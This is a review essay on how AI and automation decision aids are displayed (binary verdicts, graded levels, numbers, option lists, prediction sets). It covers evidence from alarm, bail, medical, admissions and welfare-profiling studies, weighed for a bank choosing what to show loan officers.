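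An extra level helps when it separates cases that call for different actions, and which cases those are depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose a missed fault is three times as bad as an unnecessary repair. A participant should then repair whenever the chance of a fault is above 25%. With two levels, she should respond to every alert, and her losses equal 39 unnecessary repairs. A third level changes neither her actions nor her losses, because even the warnings are right 29% of the time. With four levels, she can ignore the lower warnings, and her losses fall to 29.

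A single boundary at the threshold would be enough for a loan officer with two buttons, a fixed threshold and no other information. Extra levels become more useful if he can find out more about some applicants. In the earlier experiment with the simulated plant, some participants could check a container's raw data before acting. Checking improved their decisions with both kinds of alarm. It also reduced the number of correct orders they made in the other task with the binary alarm, but not with the three-level one. This is better support for the argument about the officer's 40 files than the 2014 result, because these participants had raw data to scrutinise.

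### When people merge the levels

The students with four levels treated the lower warnings almost like a green light and responded to most of the other alerts. Wiczorek and colleagues therefore suspected that the students had turned four levels back into two. If so, a binary alarm that stayed silent for the lower warnings might work just as well. By the same arithmetic, an alarm that went off for only the 34 most suspicious containers would produce about 11 unnecessary repairs and leave six of the 29 faults unrepaired, which is again 17 errors.

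Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020), in *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, tested this by adding a fourth group that used a binary alarm with the stricter threshold. They measured how well participants and alarm together told faulty containers from sound ones. This measure, called sensitivity, is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of faulty containers that participants repaired, F is the share of sound ones that they repaired unnecessarily, and z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, whether someone tends to repair a lot or a little.

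The strict binary alarm had the highest sensitivity and the fewest missed faults of the four systems, even though it was silent for more real faults than any of the others. Participants compensated by responding when it did go off. The four-level system also had significantly higher sensitivity than the usual binary alarm, but the three-level system did not. Of the 14 people who used the four-level system, ten ignored nearly all the lower warnings, and half responded to nearly all the upper ones.

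These results undermine the claim that people need more levels to decide well. Some of the advantage of graded alarms came from comparing them with a binary alarm whose threshold was poorly set. Zirk and colleagues still consider four levels a reasonable compromise, because few engineers would design an alarm to stay silent for some real faults when they could be held responsible for the consequences.

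The experiment also shows that decisions can be accurate even when people have little agency. Everyone with the strict alarm had the same number of misses and unnecessary repairs, which suggests that they all followed it. A machine that pressed the repair button by itself would have matched the best group. Participants had no evidence of their own, so they had no reason to go against the alarm.

Loan officers do have their own evidence, so in theory a number is more useful to them than a word. An officer with a strong impression of an applicant could let it outweigh an estimate just below the threshold, but not one far below it. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested whether people combine evidence this way. Participants judged whether an image had more blue or more orange dots, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the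 time. Some saw only the aid's answer, while others also saw how strong its evidence was.

Both groups performed about the same, and far worse than they could have by weighing the aid's evidence against their own. Their results were closest to those of the two least efficient strategies the researchers modelled. In a follow-up, *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) expressed the aid's confidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a rating or words, and again found similar performance. Other studies have found that graded advice helps, so the evidence is mixed, but a bank shouldn't assume that an officer who sees "57%" will give it the right weight.

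### What a recommendation adds to a risk level

A policy change in Kentucky is a better test of whether a verdict affects professionals who already have a graded display. Within 24 hours of an arrest, a court employee phoned a judge, who took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. The employee had scored the defendant's risk of being rearrested or missing a court date, and told the judge whether it was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24), but not the score itself.

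In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk". The scoring method and the three levels stayed the same.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used about 131,000 cases to estimate the recommendation's effect. She first compared the change in low-risk and moderate-risk cases with the change in high-risk cases, where judges received no recommendation. Decisions not to require money, which she calls lenient, rose by about half, or 15 percentage points from a starting rate of 31%.

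She then looked at defendants close to the cut-off. Someone with 13 points is much like someone with 14, but only the first got a recommendation for leniency. After the law changed, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to receive lenient bail than those just above it. The recommendation can't explain the whole gap, because the gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law. Judges had heard "moderate" for one defendant and "high" for the other, and those just above the cut-off were more likely to have a previous felony conviction. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of defendants with 14 points received lenient bail, so this is an increase of about 40%.

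The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some may not have done before. To estimate how often judges were already using them, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. Crossing that line made a difference of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, a ratio that suggests judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she concludes that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions in marginal cases by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30–40%.

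This supports the claim that a verdict influences people beyond the information it contains. But the same data show that risk levels can have this effect too. At the line between low and moderate risk, a one-point difference in score changed the label and made a lenient decision almost ten percentage points less likely, even though defendants on either side of the line had the same recommendation. The judges might have treated these defendants more alike if they had heard the scores.

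The state's choice of cut-off was also a policy decision, because the risk scores alone don't determine where it should be. Before the law, judges were lenient in 32% of cases, whereas the new recommendation was for leniency in 90%. Albright calculates that to preserve the existing rate, the state would have had to recommend leniency only for scores below four.

### Why judges followed it, and whether they lost agency

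The judges could already hear the risk level, so the recommendation gave them no new information about the defendant, yet their decisions changed. Albright suggests this was because the recommendation changed the consequences they would face for a mistake. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public can see the mistake and blame her. If she followed a recommendation, she can share the blame with the legislature that issued it.

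In her model, a judge requires money bail when

P(misconduct) × cost of misconduct > P(detention) × cost of detention.

Suppose a judge compares the loss she expects from being lenient with the loss she expects from being strict. She thinks a defendant has a 50% chance of staying in jail if she requires money bail, and she counts his detention as a loss of 1, so her expected loss from being strict is 0.5. If she counts misconduct after a lenient decision as a loss of 4, she requires bail whenever the chance of misconduct is above 12.5%. If the recommendation reduces that loss to 2.5, she requires bail only when the chance is above 20%. A defendant with a 15% chance of misconduct is then released without paying, though her estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

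The evidence for the liability explanation is partly anecdotal. Albright cites reports that judges in New York said they had released people only because the law forced them to. She also cites a school therapist who wondered how anyone could let a student go after a system had rated the student high risk. Her statistics fit this explanation but don't rule out others. Judges may have respected the legislature's opinion, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing.

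It is hard to say whether the recommendation reduced the judges' agency. A judge who had always thought a defendant should be released, but feared bad publicity, could now act on her own view, which gave her more influence over the outcome. Another judge may have thought money bail was necessary but followed the recommendation because departing from it would be harder to defend, which left him with less influence than before. The court records would show only that both judges became more lenient.

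Judges certainly kept making their own decisions. If the lenient rate in low-risk and moderate-risk cases rose from 31% to roughly 46%, they still went against the recommendation about half the time. But how often officials override advice depends on much more than the display. Researchers could learn more by asking judges, in confidence, what they would have decided if nobody could blame them. If the recommendation brought their decisions closer to those answers, it gave them more freedom to decide as they thought right.

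Even then, judges were freer only to be lenient. By the same reasoning, a recommendation to detain people would presumably have made leniency riskier for them. The state gained influence either way, because it chose which decision would be easier to defend. Defendants benefited from more lenient decisions but gained no new way to argue for one.

### Advice that describes and advice that prescribes

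Researchers had worried about strong advice well before the Kentucky study. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people online to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants without help were right 51.1% of the time, no better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 61.9% when participants saw the machine's answer, and to 74.6% when they also learned that the machine was 87% accurate. Highlighting the words that most influenced the machine's answer, without showing the answer itself, helped only slightly.

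Lai and Tan concluded that there is a trade-off between performance and human agency, but they didn't measure agency. They placed the displays on a scale from full human agency to full automation by how strongly each pushed people towards the machine's answer. By that standard, someone guessing at random has full agency. But if agency means changing an outcome for one's own reasons, that person has very little, because they have no good reasons to act on. The trade-off should also be weaker for an experienced loan officer, who may have knowledge that the model lacks.

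The researchers also told some participants, falsely, that the machine was only 50% accurate, which would have made its answers no better than guessing. These participants still followed it more than people who were given no figure did. Adding that it was right "5 out of 10 times" largely removed the effect. These figures described the machine's general accuracy, not its confidence in one case, but the results suggest that a bank should test how officers understand "57%" before relying on it.

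*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested the wording of advice more directly. The researchers asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to read eight summaries of calls to a crisis hotline and choose between sending medical help and calling the police. Some participants received advice from a language model that the researchers had trained to favour calling the police when the man in crisis was African-American or Muslim. The advice appeared either as a recommendation to call the police or as a flag for risk of violence.

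Without advice, participants showed no significant bias. With the biased recommendations, the odds that clinicians would call the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men. For example, if clinicians called the police for 40% of white men, they would call for about 51% of African-American men. The odds were also 1.49 times as high for men described as Muslim. Non-experts were affected at least as much. With the biased flags, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a significant bias.

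The clearest difference was in how often people followed the advice. Recommendations from the biased model multiplied by 2.82 the odds that a clinician would call the police, while flags from the same model had no detectable effect. Clinicians also relied less on flags when the model was unbiased, with an odds ratio of 1.57, compared with 2.74 for recommendations. Descriptive flags therefore protected people from a biased model partly by reducing the influence of any model.

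Adam and colleagues did not test a graded display, though their experiment is often relevant to arguments about them. The flag was either present or absent, so it had two values, like the recommendation. They changed what the advice was about, from what the participant should do to what might happen. A bank could do the same with a single label, such as "income may be unstable", without adding levels.

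Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for an influence that accuracy figures don't reveal. Suppose one investigator recognises 80 of 100 guilty suspects and wrongly accuses 20 of 100 innocent ones. Another recognises 90 and wrongly accuses 34. Their accuracy is similar, at 80% and 78%, and so is their sensitivity. But the second accepts weaker evidence before making an accusation. Researchers measure this standard of evidence with

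c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where H and F are now the shares of guilty and innocent people accused. The first investigator's c is 0, which is neutral, and the second's is about −0.43. A lower value means that someone needs less evidence to say yes.

Benk and Miller asked 290 participants to judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, and divided them into five groups. The first group had no AI help, and the second saw a yes-or-no recommendation that was right 70% of the time. The third saw the recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and the fourth saw it with a tool for exploring other interpretations. The fifth could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but saw no recommendation.

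Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but their standards of evidence did. The yes-or-no recommendation lowered c, the measure of that standard, by 0.19 compared with no AI help. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which was not statistically significant, and took longer, at 48.5 seconds per decision instead of 28.9. People who knew more about the task were better at it, but the advice affected their standards no less.

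Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, but it wasn't necessarily for the worse. People without AI help had a c of about 1.16, so they were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, and the recommendation moved them slightly towards neutral. Whether that is good depends on whether missing a theme is worse than reporting one that isn't there. The evidence that exploration avoids the shift is also weaker than it may seem, because the two estimates differ by only 0.10 and each has a standard error of 0.06. The real difference between the designs could be very small.

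The largest shift, 0.34, was in the group that saw a recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty. The experiment can't separate the effects of those two additions, but it gives a bank little reason to think that printing "57%" beneath the word "reject" would help an officer keep to their own standard of evidence. Removing "reject" might help more, although less prescriptive advice did no better in some medical trials.

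## The case for a single clear recommendation

Supporters of a single clear recommendation think it gives the decision-maker something definite to disagree with. A loan officer who reads "decline" can check whether the payslips support it. If he reads "57%", he first has to work out whether that is high and what the bank would want him to do about it, and he may have only a few minutes for the file. A list of options also adds work, because he has to compare them as well as study the applicant. Supporters also worry that his own estimate will shift towards a precise number, even when the number is wrong.

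How a recommendation is displayed can change how accurately people decide, how much the advice influences them, and how much room they have to act on their own reasons. A design can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### Physicians who improved on poor advice

The strongest evidence for a single recommendation comes from *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Physicians treating it have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The study's AI system compared each patient with 100 similar past patients and recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. In the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better overall than the original clinicians' decisions, but not in some kinds of complex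 case, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems.

Physicians most want help with complex cases, so the researchers chose six such cases for an experiment. Each of 228 critical care physicians decided on four to six cases, with 14 to 16 possible treatment plans for each. Five specialists had already rated every plan from 1 to 7 without seeing the AI's advice, and the researchers counted the top-rated plans as optimal. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice: one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Every physician also decided one case without advice.

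| What physicians saw | Optimal choices | Expected optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The only statistically significant difference between the formats was that physicians given a recommended treatment did better than those given options to avoid (p = 0.002). Their lead over physicians given options to consider (p = 0.14) and over unaided physicians (p = 0.077) could be due to chance. Even the significant result depends somewhat on the measure, because it was only just significant (p = 0.049) when the researchers compared the full 1-to-7 ratings, as they had originally planned. So the experiment doesn't establish that a recommendation is better than no advice or than a list of good options.

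The study does show that people can do much better than the advice they receive. Physicians who received a recommendation chose optimally in 56.3% of decisions, whereas always following it would have been optimal in 31.8%. They did this partly by changing weak recommendations into better plans, which the researchers call advice adaptation. To measure it, the researchers arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other, and called a plan "adjacent" if it was one step from the recommended one. For example, if the AI recommended a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, the same amount of fluid with one vasopressor would be adjacent.

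When the recommendation was good, physicians who saw it chose an adjacent plan in 21.3% of decisions, compared with 48.7% for unaided physicians. When it was poor, they chose an adjacent plan in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% for unaided physicians. The increase under poor advice was not significant by itself, but the two changes differed significantly from each other. When the advice was poor, adjacent plans were far more likely to be optimal than more distant ones. In one case, the share of physicians who planned to use a vasopressor only if the patient didn't respond to fluid rose by 24 percentage points. The AI couldn't have recommended this because its options included no conditional plans.

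With the recommendation, physicians chose the exact treatment it named in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. Their decisions improved on average, but that doesn't show that they could reliably tell good advice from bad.

The researchers suspect that a simple recommendation left physicians more attention for the patient. Seven physicians, five of whom had seen a recommendation, wrote that the AI had made them think harder about a case. One felt that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Some physicians who were shown several options found them confusing, and 23 of those who were shown options to avoid wanted to know what to do instead. These comments fit the explanation, but seven people are too few to confirm it. The researchers also added the analysis of adaptation after collecting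 the data. Adaptation helps only if a better plan is close to the recommended one, as it often was in these six cases.

### A recommendation with more than two answers

The sepsis experiment did not compare a binary recommendation with a graded display, since no physician saw treatments rated as weak, fair or strong. The formats differed in the instructions they gave physicians and in the number of treatments they mentioned. Even the single recommendation was fairly gentle. The screen presented it as a plan "you may want to consider" with a low risk of death compared with other treatments. Defenders of grading could reasonably say that this format, the most successful one, already included a grade.

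The result is better evidence for a graded response. Physicians who adapted the advice tended to keep its fluid plan and change the vasopressors, which they could not have done with only "accept" and "reject" buttons. They departed from the exact recommendation in about 73% of decisions. Recording only acceptances and rejections would have grouped all of these together, even though almost half were only one step away from the recommendation.

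*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which describes the thinking behind the experiment, treats a screen as a collection of separate pieces of information, each of which might help someone reason about a case. In a study with 25 physicians who thought aloud, some pieces helped to resolve a contradiction, while others prompted physicians to consider an alternative. On this account, designers can offer both a recommendation and more detailed information. The sepsis researchers suggest showing the most direct advice first and letting physicians open the rest. That would keep the simplicity of a recommendation, although the recommendation might then influence how physicians judge the details.

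### Whether extra options paralyse people

A well-known source of the worry about options is a medical experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir. In it, 47% of physicians chose an alternative to their existing plan when offered one, but only 28% did when offered two. Redelmeier and Shafir concluded that the harder choice made physicians keep their existing plan.

In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) found the opposite. They gave 402 physicians an updated version of the original case and a new one. In the new case, a patient with back pain asked for more oxycodone, an opioid, and an alert suggested anti-inflammatory painkillers instead. Across both cases, physicians chose an alternative in 44% of decisions when they were offered one and 62% when they were offered two or more. In the oxycodone case, the figures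 were 30.5% and 56.4%. Three or four alternatives had about the same effect as two.

This is a good reply to the claim that options paralyse professionals. It can't show that options improve accuracy, because the researchers deliberately wrote cases with no single right answer. It also gives supporters of a single recommendation a new reason to worry about influence. All the alternatives were similar drugs, so adding a second gave physicians hardly any new reason to switch, yet many more of them did. Chance could explain part of the increase, because someone choosing at random would switch half the time with one alternative and two-thirds of the time with two. But random choice would also have produced even more switching with three or four. Altinger and colleagues suggest that physicians may have taken the mix of options as an implicit recommendation. If so, whoever writes the list can steer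 people by adding near-duplicates of the preferred answer, while appearing to give them more freedom.

### How numbers pull judgement

In *Reducing Recommender System Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019) tested how strongly seven different displays of a recommender system's predictions influence people's judgement. Participants rated jokes after seeing how much the system predicted they would like them. The researchers had raised some of these predictions by one star and lowered others by one star, and they measured how far people's ratings moved with the false predictions.

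When predictions were shown as precise numbers, people rated jokes about 0.80 stars higher after a raised prediction than after a lowered one, controlling for the system's real prediction. The gap was significantly smaller with a binary display, at 0.45 stars. Precise numbers had the most influence of the seven displays and the binary display had the least, though none removed the effect. This supports the fear that "57%" will influence an officer's judgement more than "reject".

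Defenders of grading have a strong reply, which is that the problem seems to have been the numbers, not the extra levels. Graphical displays without numbers produced gaps of 0.48 and 0.49 stars, barely larger than the binary gap. Numbers had significantly more influence than graphics, but whether the rating was precise or vague made no detectable difference. A bank could put "borderline" on a coloured bar and perhaps influence its officers no more than a verdict would.

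In a second experiment, the effect of numbers disappeared when the researchers altered real predictions, but people moved further towards the prediction when they answered in the same format as the display. An officer who reads "57%" and presses a button isn't answering in the same format, so the number may affect him less than it would someone who had to write down their own percentage.

The binary display may also have had less influence because it hid some of the changes. If a system changes a prediction from 3.2 stars to 4.2 and calls both "recommended", people don't see the change and can't react to it. This protects them when the change is an error, but it also stops them from using the change when it is correct. Jokes have no correct rating, so the experiment can measure influence but not whether people would be better off with less of it.

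### More detail and misplaced confidence

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) studied a different way of making advice more detailed. They asked 240 people to judge whether the prices in 16 used-car listings were reasonable or too high. Everyone saw an overall verdict from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Half also saw two separate AI verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical data.

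The extra verdicts made people follow correct advice more often (in 74.7% of cases instead of 69.8%) but reject wrong advice less often (in 35.8% of cases instead of 41.9%). Overall accuracy rose by about two percentage points, which was not significant. Showing the two extra verdicts made almost no difference when they conflicted. For listings where they agreed, participants rejected only 25% of wrong recommendations, compared with 37.5% when they saw the overall verdict alone.

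This experiment shows why accuracy can be a misleading measure of human judgement. Even the most successful group, which also saw explanations, was right only 66.9% of the time, so every group would have done better by always following the AI. Any design that made people follow the AI more often would probably have improved their results, whether or not it helped them think about the cars.

The detail in this experiment consisted of separate components, not levels on a scale, but agreement can still work like a grade because two matching verdicts look like stronger evidence than a split. The researchers had made this grade meaningless by choosing listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts matched. Defenders of grading can therefore say that a false signal misled people, and that a bank whose "strong" applicants really do repay more often wouldn't mislead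 its officers. But the bank would have to check that these applicants do repay more often, and let officers learn it. Participants in the alarm experiments described earlier practised with feedback and learned how often each level was right, while the people judging cars received no feedback on their decisions.

### Advice without a recommendation

Some researchers would remove the recommendation. In 2023, Tim Miller criticised "recommend and defend" systems, which give an answer and then explain why it is correct. According to *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, such systems may lead people to accept the answer without question or reject it outright. Miller proposed evaluative AI, which points out the likely possibilities and offers evidence for and against each. For instance, a physician might learn that diseases A and C are the most likely, and then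 ask for the evidence against A. Miller expected this to fit the way people reason and leave them more agency.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested part of this proposal with 375 people in Germany. Participants estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, using 20 facts such as age, education and working hours. One group had no help. Other groups saw a recommended probability, evidence for and against a high income, or both. The evaluative AI group saw no recommendation but could click to open the evidence.

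Kornowicz measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the estimated probability that a person's income was above the median, and o is 1 if it was and 0 if it was not. Lower scores are better. An estimate of 80% for someone with an above-median income scores 0.04, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

| Help | Brier score | Seconds per estimate | Participants who mentioned a fact about the strangers when explaining their decisions |
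|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 | 92% |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 | 66% |
| Evidence | 0.185 | 56 | 59% |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 | 51% |
| Evaluative AI | 0.230 | 52 | 55% |

Evaluative AI had the worst average score, but the differences in accuracy were not significant. It was also significantly slower than a recommendation alone. The last column shows how often people mentioned facts such as age or education. This is only a rough sign of whether they were using their own reasons, because someone might describe the AI's evidence without naming a particular fact. People with any kind of AI help mentioned such facts less often than those without it, and removing the recommendation didn't prevent this.

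Supporters of evaluative AI can answer that the test was not very demanding. Participants were laypeople making four estimates about strangers, whereas Miller had important decisions in mind. Only 63% of the evaluative AI group opened all the evidence for every person. The model was also not much better than the participants, so they could learn little from it. Kornowicz reports that in a study of house prices by Le and colleagues, showing evidence for several possibilities improved decisions without slowing people down. In Benk and Miller's word-theme experiment, the group that explored evidence without a recommendation improved most between training and testing at telling real themes from false ones, though its overall accuracy was no higher.

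Some evidence also comes from professionals. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* reports an experiment in which 35 surgeons, physicians and other medical providers judged whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. For each of the 12 cases, they had no AI support, a summary of the important information, or the summary and a recommendation. They made significantly better decisions with the summary and recommendation than with no support, even though the recommendation was sometimes wrong. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions.

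The two kinds of AI support did not differ significantly, so we can't conclude that the recommendation made the difference. The timing may also have mattered. The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many participants had already formed an opinion, so they could use it to check their own reasoning. Some liked this, while others thought the recommendations lacked nuance and might bias them. A late recommendation may leave more room for a person's own reasons than an early one, however many levels it has.

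### Lists that restrict the choice

A prediction set is a list of the answers that a model considers plausible. Conformal prediction is a way of making such lists so that they contain the correct answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. Designers start with past cases whose answers they know. For each one, they calculate

s = 1 − the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.

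With 99 past cases and a target of 90%, the method sorts these scores and takes the 90th smallest. If that score is 0.70, the list for a new case includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.30. Suppose the model is classifying a picture of an animal. If it gives 85% to "bear", the list contains only "bear". If it gives 45% to "bear" and 40% to "dog", the list contains both. The 90% target applies to the average over many similar cases, not to each case separately.

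The length of the list shows how uncertain the model is, so it works as a kind of grade. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people benefit from this information. Participants identified objects in photographs, emotions in online comments, or types of names in sentences. Some saw lists whose length varied with the model's uncertainty, while others always saw three answers. Both kinds of list were about equally likely to contain the correct answer, and participants could choose an answer that wasn't on the list. In all three tasks, people were more accurate with the lists of varying length.

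This is one of the better results for grading, because people gained from seeing how sure the model was and remained free to disagree. But the experiment had no group that saw a single answer, so it can't show that a list is better than a clear recommendation. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) adds the difficulty that the best way to use such a list is not well defined. A list of "bear" and "dog" doesn't show which is more likely, and someone who considers one mistake much worse than the other would need the probabilities to choose well.

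Other researchers use prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers, to limit what people can choose. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) had 2,751 people sort pictures into 16 categories. In the strict version, participants had to choose a category from the list, while in the lenient version they could also choose "other" and pick a category that wasn't on it. People working alone were right 76% of the time, and the model was right about 85% of the time. Across the range of useful settings, people were more accurate with the strict version, even though they were bound to be wrong whenever the list left out the correct answer.

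People left the list at the wrong times, according to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024). Being free to choose an answer outside the list helped when the list lacked the right answer and the person found it elsewhere. More often, the list contained the right answer and the person still answered incorrectly.

A later experiment shows that some choice can be better than none. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people fight wildfires in a computer game. At each step, the AI scored the possible actions from 0 to 1, and players could choose any action within a set margin of the best score. The researchers varied this margin from 0, where players usually had to take the highest-scoring action, to 1, where they could choose any action. Players did best with a margin of about 0.1,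 doing about 30% better than unaided players and 2.3% better than the AI alone, measured by how much forest caught fire.

Straitouri and colleagues call the margin a "level of human agency". The margin controls how many actions a person can choose from, but she can act on a good reason only if the action it supports is still available.

The difference matters in lending. A loan has two possible outcomes, repayment and default, so a prediction set can contain either or both, which amounts to a three-level scale. Suppose a bank includes any outcome with a probability of at least 0.40. An applicant with a 0.57 chance of repaying gets both outcomes, and under a strict system the officer would be free to decide. Another applicant, with a 0.30 chance of repaying, gets only "default", so the officer would have to decline her even if she showed him a signed contract for a much better job.

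In the picture and wildfire experiments, people had little or no evidence that the AI lacked, because they saw much the same pictures and maps. A loan officer may have some, so the bank could let him choose outside the AI's set of options if he recorded a fact that the model hadn't used. This would let him act on good reasons again, but the experiments that allowed no exceptions don't show how much of the gain in accuracy the bank would keep.

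## The case that working conditions matter more than the display

The same screen can have different effects in two branches of one bank. In one branch, officers have two minutes per file and must write a memo for every override, as described earlier. In the other, they have 20 minutes and write no memos, and the manager checks a sample of both approvals and rejections. An applicant with a new job contract has a much better chance of approval in the second branch, even if both screens show "57%".

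On this view, whether people question advice depends on how much time and training they have, who is blamed for mistakes, how supervisors react, and what happens if they do nothing. Blame is as one-sided in lending as in bail decisions, because everyone can see when a borrower fails to repay, but nobody learns that a rejected applicant would have repaid.

Researchers call it automation bias when people follow a system's advice despite having information that shows it is wrong. An officer in the first branch may notice the mistake and still decide that correcting it isn't worth the trouble, even though the term suggests a lapse of attention.

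### Three categories that clerks rarely changed

In 2014, Poland introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles by how close they seemed to finding work, as the researcher Jędrzej Niklas describes in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. The software used 24 pieces of data, some from an interview in which clerks had to match each answer to a fixed list. Between 2% and 5% of people got the first profile, for those who needed little help. About two-thirds got the second, which gave access to the widest range of programmes. About 30% got the third, which included many people with chronic illnesses, disabilities or addictions. Job centres offered people in the third profile very little.

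Clerks had the final say, but according to early statistics, they refused the computer's choice in just under one in 100 cases. Niklas explains that they mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and that they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned the decision.

The three ordered profiles were a graded display, but they left clerks little to interpret. Each profile determined which help a person could apply for, so "profile III" was as much a decision as "reject" would have been.

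Job centres also used the same software differently. In many, the computer effectively made the decision, while in others its result was only part of a broader assessment. Some clerks adjusted the profile to suit the unemployed person's wishes. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish system, concludes that policy, organisation, professional factors and technology all shape how well front-line staff can oversee an algorithm.

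Clerks overrode the software in 1% of cases, but that probably doesn't mean they agreed with it the rest of the time. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed.

Unemployed people had no right to learn how the software had classified them or to demand human intervention, so they depended heavily on the clerks. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska add in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling took away the right of appeal. The challenge came from outside the job centres. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the scoring rules after a court dispute, and the state audit office found the system ineffective and said it could lead to discrimination.

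Poland's Human Rights Commissioner then took the case to the Constitutional Court. In 2018, the court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the system could use. The government decided to abolish profiling by December 2019. The ruling was about who had the authority to make the rules, so it did not settle how much judgement a clerk has to exercise.

### Overrides that leave no record

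Interviews from Virginia show how one tool can lead to different habits. All 35 of the state's pretrial agencies use the same instrument to score people after an arrest. It recommends release or detention, and a pretrial officer passes the recommendation on to the judge. Officers may override it if they give a written reason, but under state guidelines they should do so in no more than 15% of cases.

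Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 48 people in and around this system. One officer believed nobody should ever override the tool. Another, in a neighbouring jurisdiction, overrode it so often that the state questioned him. Some officers recommended detention for people charged with rape or child sex offences even when the tool recommended release, because they feared being blamed for a later crime. One preferred to override the tool and "let the judge override me". These officers protected themselves by being strict, whereas in Kentucky a recommendation seems to have protected judges who wanted to be lenient.

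Official override rates miss some of this influence. One officer told Riley they would change a defendant's answers on employment and drug use to see whether the recommendation changed, and sometimes kept the new answers. Two officers in the same agency disagreed about whether "employed" meant working 20 or 30 hours a week. These interviews can't show how common such practices are, but they are a reason to be careful with figures like Poland's 1%, since a clerk can change the profile by choosing a different answer from the list, without overriding anything.

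### A score that admissions officers could ignore

A field experiment at a selective American university gives much more precise evidence. The university had stopped requiring standardised tests during the pandemic and was receiving more applications, so it introduced a score to help admissions officers decide which files to read early. Officers saw a number from 1 to 10, which showed the tenth of the applicants someone fell into when ranked by estimated chance of admission.

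In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues trained two models to predict admission from past decisions, one using a single year of applications and the other using two. For each of 19,545 applicants, the researchers randomly chose which model's score admissions officers would see. The scores differed for 14,305 applicants (73.2%), so chance alone determined whether officers saw the higher or the lower of two defensible scores. Because the models were about equally accurate, the design also avoided deliberately giving anyone a score from a worse model.

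The university admitted 4.4% of these applicants when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. Chance could easily explain the difference of 0.42 percentage points (p = 0.21). The researchers could rule out an effect much larger than one point, but because the university admits only about 4% of the group, a one-point effect would still mean a quarter more admissions.

Some of the results by size of disagreement have the wrong sign. When the first model's score was three levels higher than the second's, the university admitted 5.3% of applicants if officers saw the higher score and 1.6% if they saw the lower one, but the paper lists this as a negative effect. The signs are also reversed for the other gaps where the first model was more favourable, but the overall estimate is correct.

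With the signs corrected, the published rates imply that showing officers the higher score raised admissions from about 3.1% to 4.2% among applicants whose scores differed by at least two levels. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance. However, applicants with a gap of five levels did better when officers saw the lower score, and choosing a cut-off after seeing the data makes a difference like this easier to find. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the score mattered on average, but it doesn't show that officers were unaffected by it.

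Lee and colleagues can't tell whether officers gave the score little weight or used it but ignored small differences. Admission rates rose steadily with the score. But the models had learned to predict officers' decisions from much of the same material that officers read, so admission rates would have risen with the score even if nobody had looked at it.

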